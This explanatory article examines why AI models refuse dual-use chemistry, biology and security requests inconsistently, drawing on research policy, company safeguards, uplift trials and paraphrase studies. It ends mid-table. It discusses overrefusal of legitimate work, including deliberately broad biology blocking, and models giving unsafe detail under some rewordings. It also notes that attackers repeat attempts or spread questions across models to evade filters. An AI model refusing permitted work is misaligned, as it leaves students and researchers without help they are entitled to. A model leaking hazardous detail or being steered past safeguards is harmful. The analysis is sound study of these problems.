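# Why AI models refuse inconsistently in chemistry, biology, weapons and security

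## What is dual-use knowledge, and why is it hard for a model to know what to refuse?

Dual-use knowledge serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm, and much of chemistry, biology and computer security fits this description. For example, a pharmacology student revising for an exam may ask an AI model how nerve agents affect the body, and someone who means to poison a relative may ask in the same words. The answer is in toxicology textbooks. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that clears away a chemical messenger between nerves and muscles, and the muscles that drive breathing fail. The student needs this to understand antidotes, many insecticides and some dementia drugs, which all involve the same enzyme. A poisoner would need to know much more, but may well start with this question. It is hard for the model to know whether to refuse because the wording doesn't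 show which of them is asking.

The companies that build these models train them to decline some requests, but a model may answer a question, refuse a rewording of it, and then refuse a harmless textbook exercise on the same subject. The line between what a model answers and what it declines is its refusal boundary. The model learns this boundary in training, and no one specifies it exactly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, traditionally trained its models either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This approach relies heavily on intent, which a question about nerve agents usually doesn't state.

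Governments faced the same difficulty earlier, when they had to decide which experiments to fund and which results scientists should publish. They still have not settled what to restrict, even though they had more time, information and expertise than a model has when it answers a question.

### Dual use in research policy

The dual-use problem is much older than the term. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a paper on risky research, treats all technologies as potentially dual-use and points out that physics and chemistry were used in warfare well before biology was. Biology became a pressing concern when molecular methods emerged in the late twentieth century, and then when someone mailed anthrax spores to American offices in 2001, killing several people.

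In 2004 the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial life-science research whose results someone could misuse. By then there were two examples from groups that were not trying to make a weapon. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) describes how an Australian laboratory, trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice, altered a mouse virus and unexpectedly made it more virulent, even in immune animals. A year later, in 2002, another group assembled the genome of poliovirus, which raised the fear that sequence information alone might be enough to construct a pathogen.

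In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel the US government set up to advise it on such work, defined "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). The definition, quoted in Epstein (2025), *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, covers research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. The word "directly" matters a lot because almost any result in microbiology could contribute to harm after enough further steps. The definition is meant to cover research that would need only a few, and whoever applies it has to estimate how many a given result would need.

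The board's hardest case came in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the board for advice, though it had no legal power over either journal. In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, mainly because, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the security risk. The board wanted the journals to publish the general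 finding without the methods. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give the full details only to authorised researchers.

This compromise lasted about three months. At a meeting in March 2012, Imperiale and Casadevall write, the board learned that redacting the papers would trigger export-control rules and that selective sharing was not feasible. The board then had to recommend either publishing each paper in full or not publishing it. The members voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. A model that can only comply or refuse is in much the same position. Partial disclosure was still possible in other cases. A journal later published a description of a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism but left out the toxin's sequence, on the argument that releasing it would be irresponsible until countermeasures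 existed.

The same month, the US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research. According to Epstein, a project drew extra scrutiny if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and its funders could reasonably anticipate one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. Reviewers then had to judge whether the project met the board's definition. Further policies followed in 2013, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The term "gain-of-function" can mean any mutation that gives an organism a new property, or only the changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. Epstein thinks this ambiguity complicated both policy and public debate for a decade.

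The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, sets out the rules now in force. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The government will no longer fund work that seeks, achieves or "has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and that could seriously harm society. Work that "could potentially result in" the same outcomes may go ahead after independent review. Whether work can be funded therefore depends largely on whether such an outcome is a substantial risk or only a possibility. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) reports that scientists are divided on the policy, and that even some who favour tighter regulation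 fear its vague wording will make the rules harder to follow.

Reviewers want a lot of information before they judge a borderline research project. The lead scientist must attest in writing to what the research involves and name the key staff. A committee of at least five people with relevant expertise analyses the risks and benefits, and then an independent body has, where practicable, 90 days to make its recommendation. An AI model gets a sentence or two from a stranger and replies within seconds or minutes. Its developer can't simply adopt the U.S. Government policy, which governs research projects rather than students' questions and does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern".

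Imperiale and Casadevall had already concluded in 2015 that the definition was reasonably precise but that experts could not agree on what fell under it, because each case requires a judgement about risks and benefits. They blamed much of this on the term "dual use". A car can carry a bomb and a kitchen knife can kill, so the term applies to nearly everything and is little help in sorting cases.

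### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal usually comes from one of several separate mechanisms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals learned in training, system-level classifiers, and offline misuse detection among the safeguards for its Astra model. Other developers use similar arrangements.

The most familiar refusals come from the model's own training. The model reads the request and declines in its ordinary reply. It may also give a partial answer. Researchers use the term "safe completion" for an answer that helps as far as policy allows but leaves out the details that would enable harm.

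A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them whatever the main model would have done. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model the company released to the general public in 2026. When a biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, adds that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A block can also come while the model is partway through its answer. Opus has its own safety systems, which may block the request again, so one question can pass through two sets of filters and two differently trained models.

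A model's response can also depend on the user's account. OpenAI's model refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Anthropic removes users who persistently try to get round its safeguards, as its executive Jared Kaplan explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Under verified access, a company checks a user's identity and purpose and relaxes the safeguards accordingly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company's strongest model for security and biology research is available to vetted organisations through such programmes. Two people can therefore send identically worded requests and get different results.

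### Overrefusal and underrefusal

Any of these layers can make two kinds of error. Overrefusal, which a medical test would call a false positive, is declining a request that the system should have answered. Underrefusal, a false negative, is answering a request that it should have declined.

People disagree a lot about the "should" in those definitions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of test questions for AI models written by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio's experts sorted the questions into three groups: those a model should refuse to answer for anyone, those it should always answer, and those it should answer only for verified researchers. Refusing a question in the third group is correct if the user is anonymous but an error if the user is a virologist whose credentials someone has checked.

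Companies also count errors against their own rules. Anthropic calls it a false positive when a classifier fires on something outside its intended scope, and for Fable 5 that scope includes dual-use professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a toxicologist's legitimate question is sent to the weaker model, that isn't a false positive by Anthropic's definition, though the toxicologist would probably call it overrefusal. Overrefusal figures from different sources can differ for this reason alone, even if every source measures accurately.

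Some overrefusal is deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model in its tests. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. OpenAI likewise expected Astra to launch with more friction than it ultimately wants.

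When a model can only comply or refuse, reducing harmful answers tends to increase wrong refusals, and vice versa. Yuan and colleagues describe this dilemma in biology, where a developer can either block many legitimate educational and research questions or be more helpful and risk giving out actionable, dangerous information. SecureBio found, however, that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. It also found that overcautious models' wrong refusals mostly fell on questions close to dangerous topics, where harmless and harmful requests are most alike, and seldom on plainly innocent biology.

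### Why harmless and dangerous requests look alike

Legitimate and harmful questions share a vocabulary. A clinician treating a poisoning, a regulator setting an exposure limit and a poisoner all name the poison and ask about dose and symptoms. A filter that reacts to alarming words will flag all three, but one that ignores those words will miss the poisoner.

Legitimate and harmful projects often involve the same work as well as the same words. Anthropic gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. SecureBio adds the study of how pathogens evolve, which helps health authorities prepare for the next outbreak but could also reveal gaps in human immunity. In cases like these, even a perfect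 understanding of every reagent and step would not be enough for a model to decide whether to help, because it would not reveal what the person intends to do afterwards.

People rarely say why they are asking. Students and working chemists see no reason to justify an ordinary question. If someone does say they want to hurt people, the decision is easy. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model should then decline even general information that it would otherwise give. But a careful attacker won't reveal this, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A stated purpose is therefore weak evidence in either direction, since anyone can claim to work in a hospital. Even a grader with time to think has trouble judging intent. Yuan and colleagues used an AI model to label prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious,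 and they concede that intent is relatively subjective and that the model labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

Computer security adds a further difficulty because defenders have to study attacks and often have to carry them out. To show that a flaw in a program is real, a security tester may need to write the same working exploit code that an attacker would. For example, while testing Astra's ability to attack software, OpenAI saw the model discover and use two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI then began reporting both to the maintainers. The reporting made the test defensive, but the earlier steps matched those of a real attack, so a classifier that examined only the technical steps could not have told the two apart. OpenAI therefore warns customers that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive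 security.

Abusive language differs from dual-use knowledge because most or all of the harm is in the text itself. If a user asks a model for a message that degrades a colleague because of her religion, a reviewer can judge the message without knowing much about what happens next. Some cases are still hard, since historians quote slurs and moderators need examples of them. An explanation of how a toxin works, however, leads to harm only if someone decides to misuse it and has materials and skill that the text doesn't provide. The data that Yuan and colleagues used fit this contrast. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, covering illicit wrongdoing (a category that includes biological and cyber risks), erotic content, hate speech and private information. Most of the dual-use cases fell under illicit wrongdoing.

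### Why a good filter still flags mostly harmless people

Even a filter that could separate malicious requests from legitimate ones very well would still refuse many legitimate ones, because malicious requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of one million biology requests are malicious, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

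| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 requests the filter flags, 95 (0.94%) are malicious and the rest are harmless. Yet the filter is excellent by the usual measures. Its Youden's J, the refusal rate on requests that should be refused minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none.

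The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged requests that are malicious is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the malicious share of flags depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would flag five more malicious requests, but the 9,999 harmless ones would still be flagged. With ten times as many malicious users, 1,000 in the million, the malicious share of flags would rise only to about 9%. For half of the flags to be correct in the original example, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500. An 85% cut in flags, the reduction Anthropic reported for Fable 5, would leave about 1,500 flags there. Even if those included all 95 malicious requests,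 only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

The calculation also treats each request as a separate event, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried fourteen times would more likely than not succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is rough, but it helps explain why developers monitor accounts over time as well as single messages. OpenAI, for instance, now monitors more context for high-risk users.

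The filter in the example blocks about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one, but it is still worth having if stopping that one request does more good than the 105 mistaken refusals do harm. Most people would readily accept that trade-off for help with a pandemic pathogen, but hardly anyone would for a question about mixing household cleaners. The filter's value also depends on whether stopping the request achieves anything. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much an answer raises a person's chance of causing harm above what they could do without it. If the same facts are available in a university library, the filter delays the 95 malicious users by only a few minutes, while the 9,999 others still go without an answer.

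## Should the line follow the topic of a request or what the answer adds?

A developer can restrict requests by topic, or restrict answers by how much practical help they would give someone planning harm. If a pharmacology student asks how nerve agents affect the body, a model under a topic-based policy declines because nerve agents are on a list. Under an uplift-based policy, it answers, because a textbook explanation brings a poisoner hardly any closer to having a nerve agent. Under either policy, the model would refuse to give a production method. The responses differ when the topic is restricted but the answer would give little practical help, which is the case for much of what students and researchers ask about dangerous things.

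Governments have used both approaches for decades, and one treaty uses both at once.

### Lists in law

In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Drug laws sort substances into schedules and put tighter controls on those that lawmakers consider most open to abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, also has three schedules. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian authority that implements the treaty, the criteria for these schedules were toxicity, past use in war and commercial usefulness.

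The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules differ mainly in how much legitimate use their chemicals have. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons, or a similarly high risk, and little or no peaceful use. WTO's *International export regulations and control* says that a state in the convention may send them only to another state in the convention. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Under the guidelines in NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, officials should consider both whether a chemical has served as a weapon and whether factories may produce it in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes.

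In all these cases, the list mostly determines who has to accept checks. A registered laboratory may study a select agent, a pharmacist may dispense many scheduled drugs, and a factory may make a Schedule 3 chemical if it accepts verification. A model that refuses every question about a listed subject is therefore stricter than the law the list comes from. An AI company's closest equivalent to registration is verified access.

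Researchers have also used official lists to build tests for AI models. For *SOSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took hazardous terms from government and international documents, such as the chemicals with the highest ratings for both flammability and instability in a fire-safety standard. They combined these terms with templates for harmful requests to produce 3,000 prompts in six scientific fields. When they sorted the prompts by type of risk, 41% concerned illicit behaviour, 26% unlicensed advice or high-risk decisions, 15% false information, and only 4% violence or terrorism. A substance's place on a list is therefore a poor guide to what harm a particular request might lead to, since a false health claim about a drug and instructions for making it would both come under the same entry.

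### The general purpose criterion

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose the treaty permits, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* from OPCW, which implements the treaty. This general purpose criterion applies whether or not a chemical is on the treaty's schedules, which identify chemicals for verification (Article II).

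Chlorine shows why the treaty needs the criterion. It is on none of the schedules, and waterworks use it. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone releases it to harm or kill. Similarly, the treaty allows police to use tear gas domestically but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. The criterion also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has developed yet.

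An AI developer can't simply copy this criterion, because it depends on intended use, which is rarely clear from a conversation with a model. Inspectors also have trouble determining intent, but they can look at quantities. If a site holds tonnes of a precursor and has no industry that needs it, that is evidence about purpose. A typed question provides no comparable physical evidence. Under an uplift-based policy, the developer doesn't need to determine the user's intent and instead estimates what a person with bad intentions could do with the answer.

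### OpenAI's change of standard, and the companies' published rules

In 2025, OpenAI moved from judging the prompt to judging the response. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the earlier policy on illicit behaviour required a refusal whenever a prompt sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled a prompt that did. Under the new policy, a response is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", which means that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Relevant features include step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and help with ideas. For example, a user who asks which strategies work best for car thieves may now get a broad overview of commonly known methods, but nothing more specific.

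The new standard is sometimes stricter than the old one. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could come from someone who runs firework displays. OpenAI's o3 model, trained under the old standard, treated the request as benign and answered in full. GPT-5, trained under the new one, withheld the figures. It referred the user to safety codes and manufacturers' data and offered a blank template for the calculation, so a licensed display operator would probably have preferred o3's answer.

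OpenAI's public rules are also mostly about consequences. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, sets a red line against using them to facilitate severe harms, including the creation of biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version, which restricted hazardous information but allowed the model to transform hazardous material that the user had supplied. This makes some sense under an uplift-based policy because the user already has the material, although a clear explanation of a difficult text can add a lot.

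Anthropic's usage policy defines its prohibitions by activity. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an outside record of the company's terms, quotes clauses against developing biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or their precursors, and against modifying them to evade detection or medical treatment. Another clause prohibits bypassing regulatory controls to acquire weapons or precursors, so the policy relies indirectly on the legal lists. Anthropic (2025) said that the version that took effect in September 2025 added a section on malicious attacks on computers, networks and infrastructure.

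Neither company's weapons rule bans a subject, and the student's question about nerve agents breaks neither rule. Yet Anthropic's initial block on biology queries to Fable 5 was based almost entirely on topic. In its published commitments, Anthropic describes capability thresholds, including one for chemical and biological weapons production, that determine which safeguards a model must have. The company may therefore, in effect, judge uplift once for the whole model and leave individual requests to a filter that works largely by subject. A user can then be blocked without breaking any published rule.

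### A decision rule

A simple calculation of expected harm and benefit shows where the two policies diverge. Suppose that *q* is the chance that the asker is malicious and Δ*P* is the uplift to a malicious asker, as an increase in probability. *H* is the size of the harm and *B* is the benefit of an answer to an honest user, measured in the same units. Answering then adds an expected harm of *q* × Δ*P* × *H* and an expected benefit of (1 − *q*) × *B*. The model should refuse when

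*q* × Δ*P* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. In the first row, one user in 100,000 is malicious, the harm is one billion units, and each honest user gains two units.

| Case | *q* | Δ*P* | *H* | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1 | about 2 | Answer |
| Ten times the uplift | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | about 2 | Refuse |
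| Ten times as many malicious askers | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | about 2 | Refuse |
| Much smaller harm | 0.00001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | about 2 | Answer |

A tenfold error in estimating either the uplift or the number of malicious askers reverses the decision. In the starting case, the break-even uplift is about 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000. Probably no one could reliably tell an uplift of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000 by reading a message.

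The last row is much easier because the harm is small and malicious askers are rare. The model should answer even if doing so turned certain failure into certain success. For a detailed method of producing a pandemic pathogen, the model can refuse without settling on a number if every plausible estimate of the uplift is above one in 5,000. A list works well in such a case because a more exact estimate wouldn't change the decision. The decision is harder when the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

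The rule also shows why partial answers are attractive. In the starting case, a full answer has a net benefit of about 1. Suppose a general overview is worth 1.5 to an honest user and has an uplift of only 0.00001. Its expected harm is 0.1, so its net benefit is 1.4, and the overview is the better choice even though the rule would have permitted the full answer. If the full answer's uplift turns out to be 0.001, giving it would have meant a net loss of 8. An overview (a safe completion, in OpenAI's terms) therefore limits the loss from underestimating the full answer's uplift, as long as the overview's own uplift is small.

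Someone could reasonably object that the rule treats a catastrophe as equal to a very large number of small inconveniences. A person who gives extra weight to irreversible harm would refuse at a lower level of risk. The rule also assumes that a refusal prevents the uplift, but the true Δ*P* is close to zero if another model would readily give the same answer.

### What trials have found about uplift

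Researchers have tried to measure uplift by giving some people access to AI models and comparing them with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

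The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no protocols, so they had to work out which materials to use and how. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The absence of classifiers makes the trial more useful for the decision rule, which requires an estimate of what happens when a model does answer.

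The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also generally got further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

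This result does not show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Given the margin of error on the main result, AI could have lowered the completion rate by as much as about 5 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 11. The break-even uplift in the starting case was 0.02 percentage points. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need more than 20 million people in each group to detect a difference that small at these success rates. Even that trial would measure the effect of eight weeks of unlimited use, whereas the rule depends on the effect of one answer.

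The trial also mostly used models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used the participants' chats and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong in one task, assembling pieces of DNA. Of the 56 people in the AI group whom the original analysis counted as having requested the right materials, only 29 went into their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 41% of those 29 succeeded. Many of the others had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle in the original analysis because only 12 of the 56 finished the task.

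Much of the failure thus came before the hands-on work, and Rodriguez and colleagues trace a good part of it to bad advice from the models. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Their reanalysis suggests that a repeat of the trial with current models could find more uplift, though it can't show that the 27 people who used the wrong pieces would have succeeded with better advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives less protection than people usually assume.

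Models do much better when the work takes place entirely on a computer. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes that by early 2025 o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether this kind of ability carries over to the people who use the models. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so evidently many participants were not using them as effectively as they could have.

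The decision rule can't use a ratio like 4.16 directly, because Δ*P* is a difference. An answer that doubles someone's chance of success from 10% to 20% has a Δ*P* 100,000 times larger than one that doubles it from one in a million to two in a million. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* makes a related criticism of Zhang and colleagues, pointing out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. That 12-percentage-point rise is substantial, but novices with AI were still wrong most of the time.

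The UK's AI Security Institute reports its result as an odds ratio, which is even harder to interpret. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus as those without it, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 5% of people could write one without AI, about 20% could with it. If half could already do it, about 82% could with AI. The institute also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for this link between use and success in the cell-growing task and did not find it.

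Completing a laboratory task is also far from carrying out an attack. Hong and colleagues did not test two large obstacles, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Such forecasts are uncertain, and experts and experienced forecasters had already overestimated the novices, expecting 12% to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

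### Objections to lists

A topic-based policy refuses many people who pose no danger. Ricin, for example, is on Schedule 1, and it occurs naturally in castor beans. A strict filter would block a gardener's question about whether the plant is safe around a dog, even though the answer would provide practically no uplift. Such a filter leaves Δ*P* out of the decision rule. It also misses unlisted substances, including new ones and common ones like chlorine.

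Supporters of lists can argue that a list is at least predictable. A toxicologist can look up which subjects a company restricts and plan around them. An auditor can test a model on every entry and count the refusals. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a chemical is on the list, though they may well disagree about whether a paragraph "materially" lowers a barrier. A company can also keep the list short by limiting it to subjects where the possible harm is enormous and few honest users need the details.

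The problem of missing substances is harder to solve. A company can update its list, but only after someone has recognised the danger. It can also add a general clause for unlisted dangers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But someone then has to judge purpose or consequences case by case, which makes the policy less predictable for anything not on the list.

### Objections to judging uplift

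An uplift-based policy targets the harm itself, but a model has to estimate the uplift from a message or two. OpenAI deals with this by looking for features that anyone can see in the answer, such as step-by-step instructions or help with a failed attempt. This is more practical than guessing at intent, but these features measure how usable an answer is, not how much it adds. A detailed procedure from a standard textbook is very usable, but it adds little for someone who owns the textbook. A model that goes by detail alone will still withhold it, and may refuse textbook exercises much as a topic-based policy would.

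Uplift also depends on who is asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts can judge a suggestion and fit it into their work. Brief troubleshooting advice might be useless to a beginner but solve a trained person's last remaining problem. Suppose that one malicious asker in 100 is trained, and that an answer raises that person's chance of success by 5 percentage points and does nothing for the other 99. A trial that recruited only novices would find no uplift, but the average across all malicious askers is 0.0005, which is above the break-even point in the starting case, so the model should refuse.

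A developer could always assume that the person asking is skilled. This would be safer, but it would mean refusing more students, who mostly lack that skill and would use the advice only to learn. The developer could instead apply a strict standard to the few subjects with catastrophic potential and a looser one elsewhere. That is a sensible compromise, though it again requires a list of subjects.

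The most difficult objection is that answers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Judging answers one at a time fails when their combined uplift is much larger than the sum of their separate uplifts. If the uplifts only added up, the rule would work, because the benefits to honest users would add up too. Suppose each of ten answers has an uplift of 0.00001, but all ten together have an uplift of 0.01. With the other numbers from the starting case, each answer has an expected harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 2, so the model gives all ten. Together, they have an expected harm of 100 and a benefit of only 20.

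Developers can partly deal with this by judging whole conversations or accounts. Someone who asks for all ten pieces is also more likely to be malicious than someone who asks for one. But Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could spread the questions across several companies' models, so that no single company would see them all. A list doesn't help either unless it includes the pieces, and lists usually leave out ordinary laboratory techniques.

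## Does the same question get the same answer when it is worded differently?

Models often answer the same question differently when it is reworded, but the wording is not always the cause. A paraphrase flip is a change in a model's decision, or in the safety of its answer, after someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. For example, a model might explain how nerve agents affect breathing to one pharmacology student, then decline when a classmate asks for the same explanation in other words. Under either a topic-based or an uplift-based policy, both students should get the same response, so the model has made a mistake with one of them. But models also change their responses when a question is repeated word for word, and few studies of rewording measure how often this happens.

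### Five wordings of the same request

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) is the most direct test of rewording on dual-use subjects. It contains 805 prompts in 115 sets of seven. Each set covers one task and has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the request, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. In an invented example about swimming-pool chemicals, a user might ask which ones to store apart (benign), ask which ones react dangerously (dual-use), or mention a neighbour they want to hurt (malicious). The three versions match in subject, detail and complexity, so a change in the model's behaviour should reflect the apparent purpose.

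GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, mainly from summaries of unsafe requests in an older data set, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each prompt conveyed the intended purpose. Four computer-science undergraduates then reviewed the sets, and 97.8% of the time they judged that a dual-use prompt had both a plausible legitimate use and a plausible harmful one. The comparison is therefore well controlled, though real users probably write less tidily.

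The researchers gave the prompts to 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer, including its own, for helpfulness and severity of harm, and the researchers used the harm score to label each answer safe or unsafe. Averaged across the models, the five answers to a dual-use request were all safe in 53.2% of the sets and all unsafe in 21.4%. In the remaining 25.4%, some wordings got a safe answer and others an unsafe one.

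These figures mostly describe the content of answers, since refusals made up only about 2% of responses to dual-use prompts. In 54% of responses, the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. In 22% it discussed the original topic in general terms, which was often unsafe too, and in the remaining 22% it answered the request directly. A mixed set therefore usually means that the model revealed too much under one wording and gave a safe answer under another.

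A student would be more likely to notice that some safe answers are much more useful than others. The most and least useful safe answers to the same request differed by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Uppaal and colleagues also returned to the dual-use prompts that had drawn unsafe answers and asked each model whether the prompt called for an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose the unrestricted answer, so they had apparently missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though its original replies had given unsafe detail. It more often failed to follow the policy than to recognise which requests the policy covered.

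The automated grading is least reliable on dual-use prompts, where it matters most. The researchers compared automated and human harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, for 120 answers. The automated scores were off by an average of 0.78 on dual-use prompts, compared with 0.17 on benign prompts and 0.21 on malicious ones. The grader mostly erred by rating dual-use answers as less harmful than people did. People also found these answers hard to grade, since a single annotator typically differed from the average of the others by 0.56. Some of the mixed sets may therefore contain five equally risky answers that the grader scored differently.

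### How often does an unchanged question get a different response?

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two identical requests can therefore get different answers. If a question is asked in five wordings, and each answer has a 5% chance of being unsafe whatever the wording, the chance that all five are safe is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. About 23% of such sets would then contain both safe and unsafe answers, and someone who saw only the results would probably attribute the difference to the wording.

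Measuring how often responses change when the prompt stays exactly the same (a same-prompt baseline) would solve this problem, but Uppaal and colleagues did not do this. They ran fifteen of their models at the default temperature and the other five at zero. The table compares their result with what chance alone would produce under three assumptions.

| | Always safe | Always unsafe | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
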